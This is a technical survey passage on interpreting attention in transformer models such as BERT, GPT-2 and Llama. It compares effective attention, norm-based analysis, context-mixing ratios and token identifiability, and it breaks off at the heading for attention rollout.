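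A more serious problem is that effective attention depends only on the output and the values, not on which weights the head used to produce that output. The table compares effective attention with norm-based analysis for the values 1, 2 and 3.

| Raw weights | Effective attention | Weight × norm |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | (0.14, 0.29, 0.43) | (0.2, 1.2, 0.6) |
| (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) | (0.14, 0.29, 0.43) | (0.4, 0.4, 1.2) |
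| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | (0.07, 0.15, 0.22) | (0.98, 0.02, 0.03) |

In the last row, effective attention ranks the first token last, although every valid set of weights with that output gives it at least 0.97. Effective attention is the shortest weight vector that gives the same output, not what all the alternatives have in common, and it spreads weight over tokens with similar values. If two tokens have identical values and weights of 0.9 and 0.1, their effective weights are both 0.5.

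Repeated words probably have similar values, so the projection could share one mention's weight with the others even if the head had largely ignored them. This may explain part of what the method seems to reveal. In an example from Sun and Marasović, effective attention highlighted every mention of "antibiotics" in a text where the raw map mostly showed [SEP]. In one from Brunner and colleagues, the largest off-diagonal effective weight linked the verb "make" to a "them" 48 positions away, although the verb has its own "them" as an object. Neither example rules out this explanation, and Brunner and colleagues warn against reading too much into theirs.

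Norm-based analysis has the opposite weakness. Its results differ for the first two rows of the table, although the head's output is the same, because it describes the terms that the head added up. That makes it better for finding what each token contributed. Effective attention is more useful for checking whether a pattern in the raw map could affect the rest of the network. Sun and Marasović recommend effective attention for studying transformers in general because it is the part of attention that determines the output. But every alternative set of weights produces the same output, so this alone doesn't make effective attention a better description of the head.

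Kobayashi and colleagues object that effective attention accounts only for whether a weight cancels, while norms also account for scale. The difference is clearest in short inputs. In the "bark" row of the earlier example, [SEP] has a weight of 0.60 and a vector one tenth as long as that of "dogs". In a 64-dimensional head, the row's three vectors would almost certainly be linearly independent, so effective attention would leave the 0.60 unchanged, whereas norm-based analysis reduces [SEP] to 14% of the total. The two methods agree more often in long inputs. Each effective weight is the dot product of the token's transformed vector with one vector shared by the whole row, so very short vectors tend to get small effective weights, and both methods reduce the apparent role of [SEP]. Norms also take less computation because they don't need the decompositions, as Sun and Marasović point out.

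### Could the head have used other weights?

The proof concerns working backwards from the output to the weights. Someone with access to the model can directly read the weights the head computed from its queries and keys, so non-uniqueness can't make an attention map wrong about where a head put its weight. But it does undermine the claim that the prediction depended on those exact weights, since others would have led to the same prediction. Naim and Asher say an explanation should support the counterfactual claim that different weights would have changed the prediction.

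The alternative attention maps matter only if the head could have produced them. Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that Brunner and colleagues ignored whether it could. Wiegreffe and Pinter had earlier raised a similar objection to the weights that Jain and Wallace set by hand. The scores that go into the softmax are dot products of queries and keys with 64 entries each, so the score matrix has a rank of at most 64. An alternative attention map is possible only if some score matrix within that limit produces it.

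They tested this on a one-layer transformer trained to classify film reviews. They took reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and, for each one, built 1,000 random alternative attention maps that were valid probabilities and left the output unchanged. They then calculated the lowest rank the scores would need to produce each map. Every map needed full rank, which was always above 64, so the head could not have produced any of them.

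The test doesn't rule out possible alternatives, because low-rank matrices are so rare that random sampling would almost never find one. Counting dimensions suggests that many alternatives remain. For n tokens, score matrices of rank 64 have 64(2n − 64) free dimensions. Of these, 64 have no effect on the softmax, because adding a constant to a row of scores doesn't change its result, and keeping the output fixed removes another 64n. That leaves 64(n − 65), compared with n(n − 65) without the rank limit. At 128 tokens, the limit reduces the free dimensions from 8,064 to 4,032. Bhardwaj and colleagues likewise conclude only that the weights are "more identifiable" than the original proof implied.

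Those remaining alternatives generally require different keys as well as different queries. If the keys stay fixed and only one token's query changes, the query has 64 entries that can vary and the output has 64 entries that must stay the same, so there is normally no continuous range of alternatives, though there may be isolated ones. Getting the rest would require changing the head's learned matrices.

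Bhardwaj and colleagues also changed the architecture to make the weights easier to identify. In one version, they shortened the queries and keys, which tightens the rank limit. On film reviews, accuracy was 0.884 with one entry per key and 0.803 with the usual 64. In another version, they gave every value 512 entries and summed the heads' outputs. The transformed vectors then stayed independent up to about 380 tokens, below the theoretical limit of 512, perhaps because related words have related vectors. Accuracy with 64-entry keys was 0.877. These were small classifiers trained from scratch, so the results are little evidence of whether a large language model would perform well with the same changes.

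Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, claims that more information is lost when a layer adds up its heads. After that, according to Cirrincione, nobody can recover what each head contributed, and the ambiguity is 704 dimensions per token in each layer of BERT-base. The claim doesn't seem to hold for an analyst who knows the output projection. The 12 heads produce 12 × 64 = 768 numbers per token, and the layer's output also has 768, so if the projection matrix is invertible, the analyst can undo it and separate the heads.

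Non-uniqueness also seems less of a problem across many inputs. Changing a head's matrices to get different weights on one text will usually change its output on others. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) shows that, for attention layers that return a single number, the outputs on all three-token inputs determine the heads. The only exceptions are that heads with identical attention weights count as one and heads that cancel each other out can't be detected.

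In *Finite Probes Suffice*, Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026) proved a related result for stacks of attention layers without feed-forward networks or normalisation. For almost all parameter settings, the outputs of every layer on d(2h + 1) + 1 suitably chosen inputs determine what each layer computes on inputs of any length. Here d is now the width of the model and h is the number of heads. For BERT-base, which has width 768 and 12 heads, this is 19,201 inputs. Each needs at most 65 tokens, which is also the longest input for which a 64-dimensional head's output can determine its attention weights.

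## Counting the residual connection, normalisation and the feed-forward network

Norm-based analysis and effective attention stop at the output of the heads. The layer then adds this output to the token's incoming vector, normalises the sum and runs it through the feed-forward network, and each step can change how much different tokens contribute. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) extended norm-based analysis to the residual connection and the normalisation after it, which they group with the heads as the attention block.

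### Splitting the attention block

The residual connection is easy to include because it only adds a vector. If xᵢ is the vector that enters the layer for token i, the sum before normalisation is

y = Σⱼ Σₕ αʰᵢⱼ fʰ(xⱼ) + xᵢ

Token i contributes two terms to this sum, while each of the other tokens contributes one. Token i's terms are its incoming vector, which always has a weight of 1, and what the heads add when it attends to itself.

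Layer normalisation looks harder to split because it works on the whole sum:

LN(y) = (y − m(y)) / s(y) ⊙ γ + β

Here m(y) is the mean of the entries, s(y) is their standard deviation, γ and β are the learned scale and offset, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so the analyst can subtract each term's own mean from it. The standard deviation doesn't split in this way, but it is a single number, so the analyst can compute it once from the full sum and divide every term by it. If y is a sum of terms yⱼ, this gives

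LN(y) = Σⱼ g(yⱼ) + β, with g(yⱼ) = (yⱼ − m(yⱼ)) / s(y) ⊙ γ

Suppose a token's own term is (6, 0, 0) and the other tokens together add (0, 3, 0). The sum is (6, 3, 0), with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of √6, or about 2.45. Subtracting each term's own mean leaves (4, −2, −2) and (−1, 2, −1), which add up to (3, 0, −3), the same as the sum minus its mean. Dividing both by 2.45 gives each term's contribution to the normalised output if γ is 1 throughout. Normalising the two terms separately would wrongly make them equally long, when the first is twice as long as the second.

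The result is one vector per input token plus the constant β, which Kobayashi and colleagues ignore. This split of the block's output is exact, but it holds s(y) fixed, so it doesn't predict what the block would produce if some tokens were missing. Without the other tokens in the example, the standard deviation would be 2.83, and the token's own term would have a length of 1.73 instead of 2.00.

### The context-mixing ratio

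To compare the two sources, Kobayashi and colleagues add up the vectors from all other tokens and take the norm of the sum, then do the same for the token's own two terms. The context-mixing ratio is

r = ‖from other tokens‖ / (‖from other tokens‖ + ‖from the token itself‖)

If the other tokens contribute a vector of norm 3 and the token itself contributes one of norm 13, the ratio is 3/(3 + 13), or 0.19. The average ratio for BERT-base is also about 0.19. The researchers measured the ratio on the 992 Wikipedia sequences from their earlier study, with some tokens masked as in training, and added the components to the analysis one at a time.

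| What the ratio includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Weights and norms | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Raw weights, residual assumed to count for half | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Norms and the measured residual | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Norms, measured residual and normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

For raw weights, the ratio is the share of a token's attention that goes to other tokens. The half-and-half assumption comes from attention rollout, a method for combining layers. It brings the ratio closer to the measured value but still gives context more than twice its measured share.

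The invented "bark" row shows a similar pattern. Its ratio is 0.90 using raw weights and 0.83 using norms. If the incoming vector for "bark" has a norm of 3 and all the vectors point the same way, the other tokens contribute 0.72 and "bark" contributes 3.15, so the ratio falls to 0.19.

Individual tokens range from 1.3% to 61.3% in BERT-base, but the average is stable. Across 25 versions of BERT-base trained from different random seeds, the average was 17.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. It also stayed between 18.3% and 18.6% on three other datasets whose texts averaged 21 to 39 tokens, compared with 122 for the Wikipedia sequences. Longer texts apparently don't increase how much context each layer mixes into a token.

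The ratio tends to fall with depth, with a rank correlation of −0.67 between ratio and layer in BERT-base and −0.98 in RoBERTa-base. [MASK], the placeholder for hidden words, is an exception, with a ratio of 19–30% in BERT-base's middle and late layers, where the average over all tokens is 15–20%. This is consistent with the training task, in which the model has to work out a hidden word from its surroundings, while most other tokens already fit their context and only have to be reproduced.

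Common words also take in relatively more context than rare ones in BERT-base, where the rank correlation between frequency rank and ratio is −0.54. The correlation is −0.71 in BERT-large but close to zero or positive in the smaller versions of BERT, so this isn't a general property of the design.

### Why attention adds so little

If the heads added a vector as long as the incoming one, the ratio would be around 50%. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to the value and output matrices, which in BERT-base tend to shrink vectors. They estimated how much a layer's combined matrix changes the length of a random vector as

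√(Σₖ σₖ²) / √d

where the σₖ are the matrix's singular values and d is the width of the model. A result below 1 means that vectors get shorter. The estimate treats all heads as if they used the same attention weights, which is a crude simplification.

| Model | Layers | Context-mixing ratio | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 2 | 37.3% | 1.86 |
| BERT-mini | 4 | 26.4% | 1.24 |
| BERT-small | 4 | 27.2% | 1.31 |
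| BERT-medium | 8 | 18.7% | 0.87 |
| BERT-base | 12 | 18.8% | 0.88 |
| BERT-large | 24 | 14.9% | 0.80 |
| RoBERTa-base | 12 | 16.2% | 1.30 |
| RoBERTa-large | 24 | 19.7% | 0.94 |

Among the BERT models, the ratio is lower in deeper networks and closely follows how much the matrices change the length of vectors. Neither pattern holds for the two RoBERTa models. The larger one has the higher ratio, and RoBERTa-base has one of the lowest ratios in the table even though its matrices lengthen vectors by 30%.

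The shrinking is also too weak to explain much in BERT-base. Reducing the context vector to 0.88 of its length would lower the ratio only from 50% to about 47%. The average ratio before normalisation is much lower, at 22.3%, which means that the context vector is less than a third as long as the token's own vector.

Much of the remaining difference probably arises because heads often give large attention weights to tokens with short transformed vectors, as seen earlier with [SEP], full stops and commas. Most of a head's attention can therefore go to tokens that add almost nothing to its output.

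Averaging is probably another cause, though Kobayashi and colleagues don't mention it. A weighted average of vectors that point in different directions is shorter than the vectors themselves. For example, four perpendicular vectors of length 1, each weighted by 0.25, add up to a vector of length 0.5.

In some language models the vectors also oppose each other. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, studied models including Llama 3.1 8B and measured each token's signed share of the attention output:

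c = α × ‖f(x)‖ / ‖o‖ × cos(o, f(x))

where o is the output and the cosine is 1 for vectors in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. They found that the first token, an attention sink, has value vectors that point against those of the other tokens. Attending to it therefore partly cancels what the others add.

Normalisation lowers the ratio further in BERT-base, from 22.3% to 18.8%. Kobayashi and colleagues point to the learned scale γ as the cause. Subtracting the mean could also change the ratio, but dividing by the standard deviation can't, because it scales both vectors by the same factor. In the earlier example, subtracting the means leaves the ratio at 0.33. If γ then halves the second entry, where the context vector is largest, the ratio falls to 0.27. In RoBERTa-large, normalisation lowers the ratio only from 19.8% to 19.7%.

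### Replacing learned attention patterns

Several studies from 2019 removed the learned attention patterns of many heads or replaced them with uniform weights. Performance barely fell, and sometimes improved. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the low context-mixing ratio explains this. If the residual connection and normalisation greatly reduce attention's effect, changing the attention weights shouldn't affect performance much.

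More recent work on language models that generate text has found similar tolerance. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) replaced the attention weights of 25% of heads halfway through training with fixed patterns based on each head's average over a set of sample texts. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 0.77% in a model with 124 million parameters and by 0.51% in one with 1 billion. *Deconstructing Attention* (2025) reports that models with simplified attention in some layers and standard attention in the rest matched the perplexity of fully standard models on Wikipedia text at every length tested.

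But the experiments by Li and colleagues suggest an explanation other than a low ratio. They fixed only the weights, so the chosen heads still mixed the values of whatever text the model was reading. At 25% replacement, choosing the heads whose patterns varied least between texts raised perplexity about half as much as choosing heads at random. Fixing those heads' patterns also gave lower perplexity than removing them, when both models trained on the same amount of text, so the heads were still useful. Their weights could be replaced because they were predictable, which doesn't require the heads' contribution to be small.

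The chosen heads were also mostly in the earlier layers, where BERT-base has its highest context-mixing ratios. This is the opposite of what one would expect if a low ratio made heads replaceable, but the models are too different for it to be conclusive.

### The residual vector already contains context

In *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023) object that the residual connection dominates the ratio, and that earlier layers produced the vector it carries. In layer 8, for example, the vector for "bark" already contains what "bark" took from "dogs" in layers 1 to 7, but the ratio counts all of that as coming from "bark".

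With a ratio of 18.8%, a token keeps 81.2% of its own vector in each layer. If these shares multiplied, only about 8% of the vector after 12 layers would come from the original token. This estimate is rough, because norms don't multiply like this and it ignores the feed-forward network and anything that returns to the token from its neighbours. Still, the final vector can consist mostly of context even if the ratio is low in every layer.

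Some evidence suggests that the incoming vector already contains much of what attention would add. *Learning to Forget Attention* (2026) uses a linear probe, a simple model, to predict a layer's attention output from the token's vector before attention. Its redundancy score, where 1 means attention retrieves only information already present, was 0.84 for GPT-2 and 0.92 for GPT-2 Medium. This fits the objection but doesn't prove it, because a probe might predict part of the output from the word's identity alone, without any context from earlier layers. About a quarter of the heads also scored below 0.5, so some attention adds information that the probe couldn't predict.

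Mohebbi and colleagues also showed that including the residual connection and normalisation in an attention map can hide a word the model depends on. They gave BERT sentences such as "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", where it must choose between "do" and "does". Only "pictures" determines the answer, and BERT was right 96% of the time on such tasks. Norm-based maps scored "pictures" noticeably higher than raw attention did. When the maps also included the residual connection and normalisation, the model appeared not to use the word at all. Mohebbi and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer their own method, Value Zeroing, which removes one token's values at a time and measures the change in the layer's output.

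Part of that result follows from the arithmetic, because the residual connection adds only to the [MASK] token's own score, so every other token's share must fall. Before normalisation, the order of the other tokens does not change. An analyst who wants to know which of them contributed most can leave out the [MASK] token's own entry and compare the rest.

The context-mixing ratio therefore measures only one step. It can support the claim that a single attention block in BERT changes a token's vector much less than the raw attention map suggests. It is also useful for comparing layers, models or kinds of token, as in the finding that [MASK] takes in more context than other tokens in the later layers. The ratio can't establish that a vector is only weakly contextual. Nor can it show that the model doesn't need the context, since a small change in the right direction may determine whether the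 model predicts "do" or "does".

### Bringing in the feed-forward network

The feed-forward network processes each position's vector separately, but that vector is already a mixture of information from several tokens, and the network can strengthen one token's part and weaken another's. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) extends the split into per-token parts to this network, which holds about two thirds of a typical layer's parameters.

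For an input vector z, the network computes

FF(z) = g(zW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

The activation function g makes it hard to split the feed-forward network's output into contributions from each token. In the original transformer, g sets negative numbers to zero. If two tokens contribute 3 and −2 to one entry, applying g to their sum gives 1, but applying g to each contribution separately gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3. The matrices W₁ and W₂ don't cause this problem, because multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each term and adding the results.

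The researchers got round this with integrated gradients, an attribution method that raises all the inputs together from zero to their actual values and adds up how much each one changes the output along the way. For an activation function that returns 0 at 0 and acts on a plain sum S, the result has a simple form:

contribution of token j = xⱼ × g(S) / S

where xⱼ is what token j contributes to S. In the example g(S)/S is 1, so the two tokens get 3 and −2, which correctly add up to 1. The bias terms get a share of their own. The analyst then multiplies each token's vector by W₂, includes the second residual connection and normalisation as before, and takes the norm.

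These shares add up exactly to the layer's output, but other shares would too. Another reasonable rule is to add the two inputs one at a time, record how much each changes the output, and average over both orders. That gives the tokens shares of 2 and −1, which also add up to 1. The attention block's output splits algebraically into one term per token, whereas the feed-forward network's split depends on the attribution rule and, with integrated gradients, on starting from zero.

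Kobayashi and colleagues applied the method to eleven BERT and RoBERTa models and two small language models, GPT-2 and OPT. They compared the maps before and after each component by taking 1 minus the rank correlation between all their cells, so a score of 0 means the cells' order didn't change. On Wikipedia text, the feed-forward network changed the map by an average of 0.21 per layer in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2. The largest changes were in layers 3 and 9 to 11 of BERT-base and in the early layers of GPT-2. This measure weights every cell equally, so some of the change may come from reordering tokens that contribute almost nothing.

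To see what the feed-forward network strengthened, one of the researchers sorted by hand the 50 pairs of tokens in each layer whose contribution grew most. Many were pieces of one word, words that form a fixed expression, or the same word at two positions. For example, the network strengthened the contribution of "rather" to "than" in GPT-2's third layer, and of "Tokyo" to the hidden word in "Tokyo is the capital of [MASK]" in BERT's last layer. The correlation with a standard measure of co-occurrence was only 0.06 to 0.14, so the network wasn't simply strengthening links between words that often occur together.

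Much of this effect disappears before the end of the layer. The second residual connection adds back the vector from before the network, which in most layers is more than twice as long as the network's output. Normalisation then reduces the effect further, because the network's output has very large values in a few entries and the scale γ tends to be small in those entries. When the researchers ignored the 1% of entries with the lowest γ, about 8 of 768 in BERT-base, the change due to the network fell from 0.21 to 0.09 in BERT-base and from 0.15 to 0.02 in GPT-2.

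The map for the whole layer is therefore fairly close to the map for the attention block alone. So stopping the analysis after the attention block probably distorts the map less than adding the feed-forward network without the residual connection and normalisation that follow it.

### Measurements on newer language models

Models such as Llama and Qwen normalise each vector before attention and before the feed-forward network, whereas BERT normalises after the residual addition. The attention block is easier to split in Llama and Qwen because each token's vector is normalised separately, so the normalisation does not have to be distributed over a sum, and the residual connection adds the incoming vector unchanged. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) derives the split for these models, since earlier derivations covered only BERT-style models.

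It also means that nothing resets the length of the residual vector between layers. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured vector norms in Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths problems. They found that the residual vector grows rapidly with depth, while the outputs of attention and the feed-forward network grow more slowly. Relative to the residual vector, each layer's contribution was fairly steady through the first half of the model, then dropped sharply around the middle, with the largest drop for attention. It rose again only in the last few layers.

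This resembles the decline with depth in BERT and RoBERTa. However, Csordás and colleagues measured the norm of attention's entire output, including what a token adds by attending to itself, so their figures are not context-mixing ratios.

They also found that in much of the first half of the model, attention and the feed-forward network tend to write vectors that point against the residual vector, which suggests that these vectors erase part of it. From the middle onwards, they mostly reinforce it. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found the same switch in Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It came between 56% and 75% of the way through the network in all but one of 36 combinations of model and task. Unlike the context-mixing ratio in BERT, this pattern hardly depends on model size.

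Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026), in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, came closer to isolating the effect of context. They took a trained GPT-style model and, from a chosen layer onwards, removed what other tokens contribute to each token through attention, keeping only the token's own contribution. Predictions generally changed less when the removal started at a later layer, though this varied from token to token. Some of this decrease is unavoidable, because a later start leaves fewer layers to disturb.

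A layer that adds little relative to the residual vector can still affect the output. In Llama 3.1 70B, layers in the second half add much less relative to the residual vector than earlier layers do. When Csordás and colleagues skipped one of these layers, the layers after it computed much the same things as before, and predictions for later tokens changed little. But the prediction for the current token changed about as much as when they skipped an earlier layer.

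## Checking whether a position still represents its word

Attention maps label their rows and columns with the input words in every layer, but only the first layer receives unmixed tokens. In layer 8, for example, a weight from "bark" to "dogs" connects two positions that each mix information from several words and may no longer represent the words on their labels.

Brunner and colleagues name three common practices that assume a position still represents its word. Analysts show attention in later layers as links between words. They add up the attention that a position receives across layers, although the position may hold a different mixture in each one. They also train classifiers to find properties of a word in its hidden vector without checking how much of the word the vector still contains. Clark and colleagues follow the first two practices in their study of BERT's heads.

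### Recovering the input token

Brunner and colleagues call a token identifiable if its input vector can be recovered from the hidden vector at its position. To test this, they ran 408 sentence pairs (21,723 tokens) through BERT-base and, for each layer, trained a 768 × 768 matrix to map hidden vectors back to input vectors. They counted a token as correctly identified if its own input vector was closer to the matrix's output than any other input vector in the sentence pair. They used 70% of the pairs for training, 15% to decide when to stop training and 15% for testing, and repeated this over ten splits.

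The map recovered 93% of tokens from the last layer, compared with 1.7% for random guessing. A small neural network did about equally well. Comparing vectors by angle worked better than by Euclidean distance, so the researchers think BERT stores a token's identity mostly in the direction of its vector.

The baseline method skipped the linear map and picked the input vector closest to the hidden vector. Hidden vectors stayed close to their inputs up to layer 4, after which this method became steadily less accurate. Later layers therefore move a vector away from its input but mostly preserve the information a linear map needs to identify that input.

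The maps also transfer between layers, but they work better from later layers to earlier ones than the reverse. A map trained on layer 1 recovers less than 70% of tokens in layers 11 and 12. One trained on layer 12 recovers 94% there and generally does even better on earlier layers. This suggests that the cues available in the last layer already exist in the earlier ones, while some early cues disappear.

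The 93% may look more impressive than it is, because the search covers only the 26 to 92 tokens of one input, not BERT's whole vocabulary. The input vectors also include each token's position and which sentence it belongs to, so a map that recovered only the position could score well. Brunner and colleagues doubt that position explains the result, because an earlier study found that BERT discards much of this information after layer 3. But the sentence pairs come from a paraphrase dataset, where many words appear in both sentences, and the map needs a cue such as position or sentence to tell the copies apart.

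A high score in the last layer also doesn't prove that the identity survived through every layer. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained transformers on different tasks and estimated how much each hidden vector revealed about its input token. With BERT's masked-word task, this information declined in the lower layers and returned in the top two, apparently with help from the context. With next-word prediction, it only declined. The 93% may therefore not hold for GPT-style models, which are trained to predict the next word rather than to reconstruct the input word as BERT is.

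Newer models do lose some tokens in this sense. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained linear probes to identify a token and its neighbours from a hidden vector in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. At the last token of a name, or of a word split into pieces, the probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers for that token and the ones before it. They suspect that the model overwrites the pieces "Star" and "Wars" as it forms a representation of the film. If so, the label "Wars" is misleading on an attention map from a later layer.

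### Measuring the token's share

The second measurement, Hidden Token Attribution, asks how strongly a hidden vector responds to each input token. It takes the gradient of the hidden vector eⱼ in layer l with respect to the input vector xᵢ, which is a table of how much each entry of eⱼ changes when an entry of xᵢ changes very slightly. The share of token i is the norm of its gradient divided by the sum of the norms for all tokens:

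cᵢⱼ = ‖∂eⱼ/∂xᵢ‖ / Σₖ ‖∂eⱼ/∂xₖ‖

Brunner and colleagues applied this to the same 408 sentence pairs.

| After layer | Median share of the position's own token | Positions where another token has a larger share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

Even after layer 12, the original token typically contributes about six times the 1.7% it would under an equal split among 58 tokens, the reported average length. From layer 4 on, nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs tend to keep more of their own input than determiners, prepositions and pronouns. Most of the context comes from nearby words, but distant words contribute more in later layers. In one sentence about a business that doesn't "fit" a company's "strategy", neighbouring words contribute to the vector for "fit" first, and "strategy" and the second "fit" in the paraphrase contribute later.

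These shares seem to contradict the context-mixing ratio, which averages only 18.8% per layer in BERT-base, although Kobayashi and colleagues regard their low ratio as consistent with the finding that tokens remain identifiable. Part of the discrepancy arises because Hidden Token Attribution adds the lengths of gradients, while the context-mixing ratio adds the vectors from other tokens before measuring the length. Suppose a token contributes a vector of length 1 to its own position, and 57 others contribute perpendicular vectors of length 0.04. Adding the lengths gives the others a total of 2.28 and the token a share of 30%. Adding the vectors first gives a context vector of length 0.30 and a ratio of 23%. This can't be the whole explanation, because the gap should then be narrower in shorter texts, but both measures change little there.

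Hidden Token Attribution also differs in using plain gradients, which Kobayashi and colleagues criticize for ignoring the size of the input. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) distinguishes sensitivity, how much the output changes when an input changes, from saliency, how much that input contributed. Hidden Token Attribution measures sensitivity, so the 10.7% is a token's share of the vector's total sensitivity and only loosely a share of its content.

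Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, corrected for this by multiplying the gradient by the input vector before taking the norm. They used the corrected version only on single layers, so it doesn't give a figure to replace the 10.7%. It is also slow, taking about two hours for 256 short film reviews, while all the weight-based and norm-based maps they compared took five seconds.

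### How a token can be recoverable but outweighed

Recovery requires only that a token leaves a distinctive trace, which can be much smaller than the contributions of other tokens. Suppose the input vectors for "dogs", "bark" and [SEP] are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and a later layer contains these mixtures:

| Position | Later vector | Closest input vector | Closest after a linear map |
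|---|---|---|---|
| "dogs" | (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | "dogs" | "dogs" |
| "bark" | (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) | "dogs" | "bark" |
| [SEP] | (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) | "dogs" | [SEP] |

Each later vector is the same mixture, (0.5, 0.1, 0.3), plus 0.1 of the token's own input vector. The entries always sum to 1, so a linear map can subtract the shared mixture multiplied by that sum. For "bark" this leaves (0, 0.1, 0), which points in the direction of its input vector. The map recovers "bark" perfectly, even though "bark" supplies only 20% of the vector and "dogs" supplies 50%.

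In a real model the context differs from text to text, so no single subtraction would work. But a vector with 768 entries can hold a token's identity in directions that the context barely affects. In BERT's last layer, the map failed to recover 7% of tokens, while another token contributed more than the original at 30% of positions. So at about 23% of positions or more, the map recovered the original token even though another token contributed more.

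An analyst can keep the word labels on a map from a late layer of BERT, since the recovery result shows that most positions can still be traced to their own tokens. But that result doesn't justify treating the weight on a position as the weight on its word. Suppose a head in layer 7 gives the position of "dogs" a weight of 0.5. The vector there is the output of layer 6, where the median share of a position's own token is 14.4%. As a rough estimate that ignores norms, only 0.07 of the 0.5 goes to the word "dogs", and the rest goes to context mixed into that position. Other positions may also contain some of "dogs", so estimating the word's total weight requires combining the layers, as attention rollout does.

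### Local attention and contributions from the input

In *Telling BERT's Full Story*, Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020) measured how quickly attention maps stop describing the input words. They applied Hidden Token Attribution to the output of each head on 1,800 examples of at most 64 tokens, short enough for BERT-base's attention weights to be unique. They calculated contributions once from the vectors entering the head and once from the original input.

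Contributions from the vectors entering the head closely matched the attention weights, with a correlation above 0.85 in 90% of heads. For contributions from the original input, the correlation was below 0.5 in most heads after four layers, and the median was below 0.25 in the last four layers. Pascual and colleagues conclude that attention maps show how a head combines the vectors it receives, but not which input words it is combining.

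The first result is partly guaranteed by construction, because plain gradients within a single head rank tokens much as the raw weights do. It confirms that Hidden Token Attribution tracks attention within a head, but it doesn't show that either one measures contribution.

The second result matters more for interpretation. BERT's heads attend mostly to earlier tokens in the first layers and mostly to later tokens in the last ones. Traced back to the input, though, the contributions to the last layers come fairly evenly from both sides, because the later positions already contain earlier context. An analyst who looked only at the attention maps could wrongly conclude that the last layers collect information mostly from the words that follow. Bastings and Filippova argue for using saliency methods to find which input words matter for a prediction, since these methods cover the whole path from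 input to output.

Positions in newer models also differ in how much context they hold. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, trained a copy of each model to reconstruct the preceding text from the hidden vectors at a single position. In models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, reconstruction worked best at determiners and punctuation and worst at nouns. This fits the BERT finding that determiners keep less of their own input than nouns do. A column labelled "the" or "," may therefore represent the preceding text more than it represents the token.

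### What invertibility implies

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a much stronger form of recoverability for GPT-style models in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. Two different prompts almost never produce the same final-layer vector at their last token, so this single vector determines the whole prompt.

The proof treats the distance between the two prompts' vectors as a function of the model's parameters. With smooth activation functions, the squared distance is real-analytic, so it is either zero for all parameters or zero only on a set that a random draw has no chance of hitting. The researchers rule out the first case by constructing parameters for which the vectors differ. They then show that a finite number of gradient descent steps can't move a randomly initialised model onto that set. Exceptions have to be built deliberately, for instance by giving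 two tokens identical input vectors.

Their experiments agree with the proof. Among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, they found no two with the same vector in any layer of the models they tested. They also recovered prompts with an algorithm that goes from left to right, trying tokens at each position until the model reproduces the observed hidden vector. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds. However, the algorithm needs the hidden vectors at all positions. The researchers leave efficient recovery from the last vector alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise notes that the proof guarantees a single correct answer, but that computing it is the hard part.

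Real models also store numbers with limited precision, which the proof does not account for. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no identical vectors in Llama 3 or Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but some at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers.

These results mean that anyone who stores a model's hidden vectors is in effect storing the user's text, but they matter much less for interpreting attention maps. The proof holds even for a randomly initialised model, and it covers every token in the prompt, including those with negligible attention weights. Two vectors count as distinct even if they differ by only one part in a million. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof to the model's output probabilities, so in theory every token affects the prediction at least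 minutely, but the proof doesn't identify which tokens affect it substantially.

The proof can't justify the labels on an attention map either. If the last vector determines the whole prompt, it identifies "dogs" just as surely as "bark". The better evidence for the labels is how easily a simple method recovers each token. In BERT, Brunner and colleagues found that linear maps recovered neighbouring tokens much less often than the position's own token, and that their success fell with distance and depth. The Llama probes, by contrast, failed on the last tokens of names. The proof implies that the information was still there, but it was no longer in a form that a linear map could recover.

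## Combining layers with attention rollout and attention flow

Tracing an attention weight from a late layer back to the input words requires the attention maps of all the layers below it. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two methods for this, attention rollout and attention flow. Both use only the attention maps and require no gradients or retraining.

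### The two algorithms

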